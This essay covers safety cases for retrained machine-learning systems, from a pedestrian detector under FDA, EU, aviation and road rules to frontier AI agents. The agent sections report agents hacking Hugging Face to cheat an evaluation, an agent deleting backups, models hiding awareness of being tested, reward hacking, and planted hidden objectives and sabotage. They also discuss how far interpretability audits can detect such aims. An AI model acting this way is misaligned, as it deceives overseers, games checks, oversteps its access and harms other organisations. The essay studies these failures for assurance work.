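Suppose a company has approval for a car that drives itself on city streets at up to 50 km/h. Its pedestrian detector, version A, relies on the pattern of two moving legs and misses too many wheelchair users and people in long coats. The company adds 20,000 pictures of such people to the training data and retrains the detector to get version B. On a test set of 10,000 difficult encounters, A misses 200 pedestrians and B misses 180.

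B passes the regression test, but the totals don't show that B finds 90 people whom A missed and misses 70 whom A found. The engineers have to decide what to do with each of the six kinds of evidence in the safety case for A.

| Evidence for version A | Decision for version B | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Carry over | The streets, speeds and hazards are the same, though the company may want to add a separate limit for wheelchair users |
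| Checks on the training data | Carry over for the old pictures, repeat for the new ones and for the combined set | The new pictures may have wrong labels or change the balance between day and night |
| Test results | Repeat | They describe A, and if engineers chose the new pictures by studying A's failures on the test set, they need a fresh test set too |
| Explanations | Repeat | They describe A, though investigators still need them for A's past decisions |
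| Tests of the tracking and braking software | Carry over only if a comparison shows that B's errors resemble those the tests covered | A tracker that copes with isolated misses may fail if B misses someone for several frames in a row |
| Field record | Carry over only if a comparison shows almost no new failures | It describes how A behaved on the road |

The field record is the most valuable item and the hardest to keep. Let p_A be the probability that a car with version A fails to slow down in time for a pedestrian, let p_B be the same probability for version B, and let d be the probability that B fails where A would have succeeded. Each of B's failures is either one that A would also have had or a new one, so

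p_B ≤ p_A + d.

Suppose cars with version A have passed 3 million pedestrians without such a failure. This shows with 95% confidence that p_A is below one in a million. To show the same for d, the company needs another 3 million encounters with none in which B fails and A succeeds. Together, the two results show with at least 90% confidence that p_B is below two in a million.

If the company kept its recordings, it can run B on them instead of driving for another year. People need to examine only the encounters where the two versions differ, because any failure that both share already counts in p_A. If the company compares the versions on 3,000 encounters, it can show only that d is at most one in 1,000, and A's excellent record adds almost nothing to the case for B. Replaying is also limited because once B would have braked earlier or later than A did, the rest of the recording no longer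 shows what B's cameras would have seen.

### What an explanation of the change can do

The engineers compare the two versions' attributions and then check the result by covering parts of the pictures. They find that B relies less on legs and more on heads and shoulders. This accounts for the improvement with wheelchair users. It also suggests a new weakness with people under umbrellas, whose legs are visible but whose heads are often hidden.

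The test set includes only 50 people with umbrellas. A missed one of them and B missed four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The engineers collect 1,000 more encounters with people carrying umbrellas and find that A misses 20 and B misses 90. The explanation showed the engineers what to test, but the safety case should cite the 90 misses as evidence.

Whether B is still an improvement depends on the weather. Suppose A misses 10% of wheelchair users and B misses 3%, and that 2,000 of every million pedestrians use a wheelchair. Per million pedestrians, B misses 140 fewer wheelchair users than A. In a dry city where 1,000 of every million pedestrians carry an open umbrella, B misses 70 more umbrella carriers than A, so it is better overall. In a rainy city with 30,000 umbrella carriers per million, it misses 2,100 more. The company could release B in the dry city and keep A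 in the rainy one while it trains version C, but wheelchair users in the rainy city would have to wait for a safer detector.

Suppose the company releases B to 500 cars in the dry city, which drive a million kilometres in a month. With A, a separate guard had to brake for an undetected pedestrian once every 10,000 kilometres, so the company expects about 100 such events. It will withdraw B if there are more than 120. If B is no worse than A, the chance of withdrawing it by mistake is about 2%. If B needs the guard 50% more often, the chance of withdrawing it is 99%. A dynamic safety case needs this sort of live measurement, which gives an answer within a month, unlike counting deaths.

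The explanation becomes dangerous when the company uses it to avoid a test. Suppose the attributions for night-time pictures look the same for both versions, and the engineers conclude that A's night-time results also apply to B. They could be wrong if they compared too few pictures or if the attributions are unfaithful to one of the versions. They could also be wrong if B has a higher reporting threshold, which attributions do not show, and therefore misses people in dim light.

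The engineers can use the 70 new misses to check how much the explanation covers. If 60 of those people had their head or shoulders hidden, the shift from legs to heads accounts for most of the harm. If only ten did, something else has changed too, and the engineers should keep looking. They should also retrain A on its original data with a different random starting point and compare attributions again, since some of the apparent shift may come from retraining alone. Even if the explanation passes both checks, they should use it only to decide which tests to run first. It can't show that the remaining tests are unnecessary, because the tests revealed how much the explanation had left out.

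### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some future changes to a medical device in advance. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The company submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Updates that follow the plan do not need a new submission.

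For a network that predicts when patients can come off a ventilator, a plan might allow yearly retraining on new patients but no new input features, and require an AUC of at least 0.92 with no loss of accuracy in any age group. The plan does not have to include explanations of the model's decisions. A company may offer them as supporting evidence, and the FDA has separately asked for logic that clinicians can review, but the decision to release an update depends on the tests in the plan. The tests must therefore cover the right things, since a plan for the pedestrian detector that limited only total misses would have allowed the release of version B.

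Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider normally has to repeat the conformity assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

Unlike the FDA's plans, the Act requires a form of explanation. High-risk systems must be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Act does not prescribe a method for producing explanations or a test of their faithfulness. People also have a right under the Act to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. John, whose bank rejected his loan application, could ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. To answer accurately, the bank would need to have kept the version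 used in his case. The explanation would not have to remain true of the version used for his next application.

The starting dates for high-risk systems have moved. The Act first set 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on those two dates in May 2026. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) reports that new rules apply from 2 December 2026, but that is a year before the first postponed date for high-risk systems.

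### Aircraft

The AI Act applies to cars and aircraft only indirectly, through sector rules that must take its requirements into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the rules it proposed in November 2025 as a response to those requirements.

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a French white paper with contributors from Airbus, Renault and the railway company SNCF, judged that concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation is correct were "still lacking". They wrote that precise and correct explanations would give a certification authority confidence, but that nobody could guarantee such explanations were possible. Their paper covers only models that finish learning before they enter service, so it does not address the harder problem of keeping an explanation correct through updates.

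Delseny and colleagues were more positive about using explanations to investigate failures. After an accident, engineers need to find the root cause and the scope of the failure, meaning the other situations in which it would happen. They point out that the scope is hard to establish because the learning algorithm produced it internally. An engineer who fixes a fault without knowing its scope cannot be sure the update has removed it.

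In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA made it a formal objective that an applicant should ensure the validity of the explanations a system gives its users. This objective addresses the 2021 gap but doesn't fill it, because EASA suggests no way to comply, as it does for several neighbouring objectives such as clarity and relevance. The outlook is somewhat better than in 2021 because engineers can now catch many unfaithful explanations by intervening on the model, but an applicant still has no agreed standard to meet.

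How much explanation EASA expects depends on what the user has to do. People who work alongside a system need explanations to cooperate with it, and someone who can override it needs enough information to decide when. A fully autonomous system has no users, so the concept paper requires no explanation for them. This suggests that user explanations are meant to help people act, not to be the main proof of safety, since otherwise the most autonomous systems would need the least proof. Developers and investigators also need explanations, which the paper covers separately.

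EASA suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations, which seems risky. In the experiments with pilots and web agents, people who trusted a wrong answer were the ones who most needed a reason to check it.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists testing, robustness, performance monitoring and control of software versions under assurance, and explanation under a separate heading, transparency. It says the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. EASA also warns that systems may be sensitive to model updates, and suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect declining performance and drifting data after deployment. The paper does not suggest comparing explanations before and after an update.

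None of this is yet binding law for aviation. Public comments on the November 2025 proposal closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* states that current certification specifications do not adequately cover explainability, and it uses a special condition to fill the gap.

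### Road vehicles

The main documents on automated road vehicles rely on safety cases more than on explanations.

| Document | Safety case | Explanation of a model's decisions | Changes after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The Act leaves the details to regulations | Absent | The government must monitor authorised vehicles and can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation |
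| UN regulation on automated driving systems, whose text an expert group approved in January 2026 | Required | Absent | Manufacturers must monitor vehicles in service and report safety problems |
| UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 | Required | Allowed as evidence | Engineers must review the parts of the case that a change affects and track indicators linked to its claims |
| ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in 2024 | Required, as an assurance argument for the AI system | Allowed as evidence | Engineers monitor the system in use and reassess it after retraining |

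The last two are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The British Act requires authorised vehicles to drive safely and legally, and the government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, recommended that companies submit a safety case. The Act also creates inspectors to investigate incidents. They may well want explanations, though the Act does not require a car to produce them.

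Bloomfield and colleagues describe UL 4600 as one of several standards that set outcomes and let the company choose how to achieve them. The company with the pedestrian detector could therefore include its comparison of attributions in the revised safety case for version B, along with the umbrella tests that the comparison had prompted. It could also comply without the comparison, provided the tests and the field data supported its claims. If it left out the umbrella tests, an assessor who knew about them would have good reason to reject the case.

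## Explanations in safety arguments for AI agents

A company that worries its detector will miss pedestrians carrying umbrellas can record 1,000 of them and count how many it misses. The developers of a software agent have no such list of situations to test. Someone might give an agent access to a firm's code, email and internet connection, and ask it to find out why last month's sales figures are late. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes agents that work autonomously on open-ended tasks, possibly in financial services, AI research or critical national infrastructure.

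An agent given an open-ended task can cause harm that testers may not anticipate. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they could get away with cheating on an evaluation. A tester listing the hazards of that evaluation could easily have left out an attack on another company.

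Agents also change as they work. The agent that deleted someone's backups did so because of a note it had written a month earlier, and a test that began without any notes would have missed the problem. Developers often release new versions too, so test results go out of date quickly.

A language model may also detect that it is in a test. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 simulated tasks without a harmful action. If the tasks were a fair sample of its work, the developers could say with 95% confidence that it takes a harmful action in fewer than one task in 1,000. But if the agent can detect simulations and behaves differently in real jobs, the 3,000 tasks show only how it behaves in simulations, and running another 3,000 would not show how it behaves in real jobs.

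### From "it cannot" to "it will not"

The first safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly avoid this difficulty by arguing that the system is unable to cause serious harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case for a large language model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in 10 million per year. Showing this from operating history alone would take about 30 million years without such an event. The sketch therefore argues that the model is not capable enough to cause harm on that scale even if it tried. Experts set a limit for each dangerous capability, and tests show that the model stays below it.

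The sketch also includes a buffer for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once improvements use up the buffer, the developers must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

This argument doesn't require explaining why the model behaves as it does, but it fails as soon as the model becomes capable of the harm. An agent that can find and exploit security flaws for a firm's own security team can also attack other firms. For such systems, Buhl and colleagues expect developers to argue either that safeguards are effective or that the system will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. They add that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of these systems.

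Claims about what an agent will do are much harder to test than claims about what it can do, especially if the agent recognises tests. Evidence from inside the model might help distinguish an agent that is safe from one that only behaves safely when tested. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a broader case for such evidence, arguing that people don't use AI in many high-stakes settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. He also hopes that looking inside models might let developers systematically block jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) instead of discovering them one at a time.

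### When a search finds nothing

A developer who wanted to use internal evidence in a safety case would probably argue as follows:

1. If the agent had a harmful aim or plan, the method would probably show it.
2. The method shows none.
3. So the agent probably has none.

The strength of this argument depends on the detection rate, d, which is the probability that the method reveals a harmful aim if there is one. It also depends on the prior, p, which is the probability of such an aim before the search. If the method never raises a false alarm, the probability that the agent has a harmful aim despite a clean result is

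p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

A small rate of false alarms would barely change the result.

| Detection rate | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.10% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 75% | 0.25% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 10% | 0.90% | 9.1% | 47% |

A report of a clean result would look the same whether the method detects most harmful aims or few of them. If the prior probability that an agent has a harmful aim is 10%, a clean result from a method that detects 90% of such aims lowers it to 1.1%. A clean result from a method that detects only 10% lowers it to 9.1%, a change hardly worth reporting.

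Suppose the developers do not know which method they have and think a detection rate of 90% is as likely as one of 10%. After one clean search, they should be as confident as if the rate were 50%, which leaves a 5.3% probability that the agent has the aim. Repeating the search helps much less than it would if each search had an independent 50% chance of revealing the aim. In that case, ten clean searches would lower the probability to about 0.01%. If the true rate is either 90% or 10%, they leave it at 1.9%, because a method with a 10% detection rate could also produce ten clean searches when the aim is present.

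The detection rate therefore needs its own evidence. One way to get it is to plant a hidden objective in a model and see whether people who don't know about it can find it. Anthropic did this in a blind auditing game. One team trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, would score highly. The model had learned 52 behaviours that served this objective. Four other teams received the model and a sample of its training data, investigated it freely, and then had to explain the cause of one of the 52 behaviours. Three of them found the objective.

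Three out of four teams finding the aim is consistent with any detection rate from 19% to 99% (95% confidence interval). The game also involved only one aim in one model, so it shows more about how teams differ than about how often they would find other aims. To show with 95% confidence that a method detects at least 90% of planted aims, researchers would need to plant aims in 29 models and find every one. To show that it detects at least 99%, they would need 299 models.

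Even then, the rate would apply only to aims like the planted ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes a test on a model trained to openly sabotage its developer. An audit that catches such a model may miss a subtler problem. Planted aims may also be easier to find because of how researchers plant them. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activity that broad training mostly does not. If a harmful aim grew out of months of ordinary training, the rate measured on planted aims would probably overstate the chance of finding it.

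The detection rate also depends on how much of the agent's activity people examine. Suppose a plan is visible at 20 of the million positions in the text of a long task, and auditors read the activity at 10,000 positions chosen at random. They have an 18% chance of reading at least one of the 20, so the detection rate cannot exceed 18%, however accurate the method is. An automatic monitor can read every position, but someone has to choose its alarm threshold, and the thresholds of Tsatsos's probes did not carry over well between sets of prompts.

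Even if the search established that the agent had no harmful aim when the auditors examined it, the agent could still form one during a task, in response to something it read or wrote. It could also do harm without one. The agent that deleted the backups was apparently trying to free disk space, and a perfect account of its plans would have shown only that. The safety case would also need evidence about careless mistakes, which are probably much more common than harmful plans.

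### What developers have found inside models

A search that finds something is more useful, because other people can check the finding. The best example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences, using two copies of the model. The first copy receives the list of numbers at some point in the computation and writes a description of it. The second tries to reproduce the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the reproduction as accurate as possible, so the description has to contain the information the second copy needs.

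In the audit, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Someone who read only Claude's answers and written reasoning would have missed these cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts.

This finding is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it weakens other evidence in the safety case. Suppose an agent behaves well in 1,000 tests, but its activity shows unspoken awareness of being tested in 300 of them. With only the other 700 tests as evidence, the upper limit on its rate of harmful behaviour rises from 0.3% to 0.43%. This matters little if the 300 tests were a random selection. But if they include all 40 tests in which the agent could have done serious damage, the developers know almost nothing about what it would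 do in a real situation of that kind.

A model may recognise that it is being tested and still behave as it would have without that awareness. To check whether awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic in 2025 weakened the pattern of activity that accompanies it in one of its Claude Sonnet models. In some tests the model then behaved worse, which suggests that its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising the test. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

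Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave their tool to automated auditing agents investigating a model that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data. This matters for outside auditors, since a company may not want to share that data.

A result from the tool that showed no harmful plan would be harder to trust. The training rewards accurate reproduction of the numbers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. If a plan accounted for only 1% of the variation in the model's activity, a description that never mentioned the plan could still allow 99% accurate reproduction. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models the researchers tested. Still,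 an auditor who reads 500 descriptions and sees no harmful plan has little evidence that the model lacks one until someone measures how often the tool describes such plans when they are present.

Detection is easier to measure when people can recognise the bad behaviour afterwards. One example is reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, such as by finding the answer key instead of solving the problem. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and has built probes that detect it in real time. Researchers can compare such a probe's alarms with what the agent did, and count misses and false alarms. A safety case could cite those counts for the kinds of task the researchers examined. Researchers cannot count misses and false alarms in this way for a hidden aim that has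 never affected the agent's behaviour.

### How far to rely on internal evidence

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of the mechanisms inside models. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model has proved difficult to produce. Turning a model's internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that do this. But the team does not think these tools are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

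One reason for the change is that other evidence is getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down may also be able to plan something harmful without writing it down. This increases the value of internal evidence without making the tools any more accurate.

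Another reason is to investigate past incidents. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey writes that finding out why often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time. Internal evidence seems better suited to investigating an incident than to searching for unknown aims, because investigators know which action they want to explain and when it happened. They can list a few possible causes and look for evidence that distinguishes them, much as the NTSB did for the car in Tempe.

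Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda once thought that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but in 2025 he argued that neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour was likely to provide them for systems far more intelligent than people. One of his reasons is that it is extremely hard to prove that something is absent from a network. Researchers would have to know how much of the network they needed to understand, and even their best tools leave some of its activity unexplained, which might be unimportant or might contain the plan they were looking for.

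People who put more hope in interpretability can reply that behavioural tests have a worse problem. If a safe agent and a dangerous one would give the same answers in every test developers can run, developers cannot tell them apart by testing, but the agents' internal activity might differ. This is a good reason to examine that activity, though it doesn't show how often the difference would be visible. Nanda objects to demanding certainty from interpretability when the available methods cannot provide it, but he still thinks interpretability is worth doing.

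His alternative, which he describes in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. He includes probes, which he calls simple and boring but effective. For the portfolio to work, its methods need to make different mistakes. Suppose two methods each detect 75% of harmful aims. If their misses are independent, together they detect about 94%, and two clean results lower a 10% prior probability of a harmful aim to 0.7%. If both miss the same aims, the second method adds nothing, and the probability stays at the 2.7% given by one clean result. An investigation of the training data may add more to a probe than a second probe trained on the same examples, which would probably miss many of the same aims.

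Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field published that November, which asks whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow. They say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability itself. That risk is greatest when a method finds no problem, because a mistaken all-clear, unlike a false alarm, usually ends the investigation.

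*The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (Mickens, 2026) concludes that no safeguard that relies on a linguistic account of a language model can be completely sound, because these models compute with lists of numbers rather than in language. They convert text to numbers at the start and numbers to text at the end, losing something each time. The conclusion applies to safeguards that rely on written reasoning, a model's criticism of its own answers, or probes for concepts that people have defined in words.

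The conclusion seems right, but safety cases rarely depend on a completely sound method. They usually claim that the risk is low enough. A probe labelled "deception" may detect something that doesn't quite match the English word and still raise an alarm before 95% of the incidents in a fair test. Mickens's argument rules out treating a clean result as proof, but it doesn't establish whether the detection rate is 20% or 95%, which would make a large difference to a safety case.

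### Does the safety case come too late?

Developers often collect this evidence when they have almost finished a model and want to release it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say they think safety cases for frontier AI generally have this problem. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds at it are only one step in a long argument for its safety. The main argument in published work on frontier AI is that a model is safe to release because its developers tested it and found nothing wrong.

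They want a safety case to begin with earlier decisions. For example, a company might have to justify using a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. It might also change the training to limit what the model learns about chemical and biological weapons. They object to dividing the case into stages such as pre-training, because a decision at one stage affects the others. They also reject a suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think the more capable and opaque a system is, the more its safety may depend on the organisation that runs it.

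Feakins and colleagues also criticise the reasoning in some of the arguments. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. A safety case that cited a clean internal search without a detection rate would have the same gap. They fear that the result will be "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision the company has already made. The safety case for the Nimrod showed how dangerous that can be. They add that the long use of safety cases in other industries gives AI developers no reason to adopt them if the developers borrow the name without the methods.

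Some of this criticism applies more to what researchers have worked out so far than to the idea itself. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers in some industries produce a safety case before they build a system and update the case throughout the system's life. They used deployment as their main example but noted that a safety case could also inform a decision to begin training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the life cycle and that other researchers mention steps during development. They also describe the testing methods in this work as rigorous.

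The best reply is that late evidence matters more for language models than for aircraft. An engineer who chooses a thicker wing spar can calculate beforehand how much more load the wing will bear. Barez and colleagues write that AI developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A careful training plan can't show whether the finished agent will behave differently in a test than in use, so someone has to examine the agent itself.

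But that examination can't replace a record of the agent's development, because developers need the record to set the prior probability that the agent has harmful aims. Suppose a search detects 90% of harmful aims and finds none. If the developers had good reason to start with a prior of 1%, the remaining probability is 0.1%. If the logs show that the agent repeatedly cheated during training and was rewarded for it, a prior of 50% might be more reasonable, and the same result leaves a probability of 9.1%. To reduce that to 1%, the search would have to detect 99% of harmful aims, and the developers would need those 299 planted models to show that it did.
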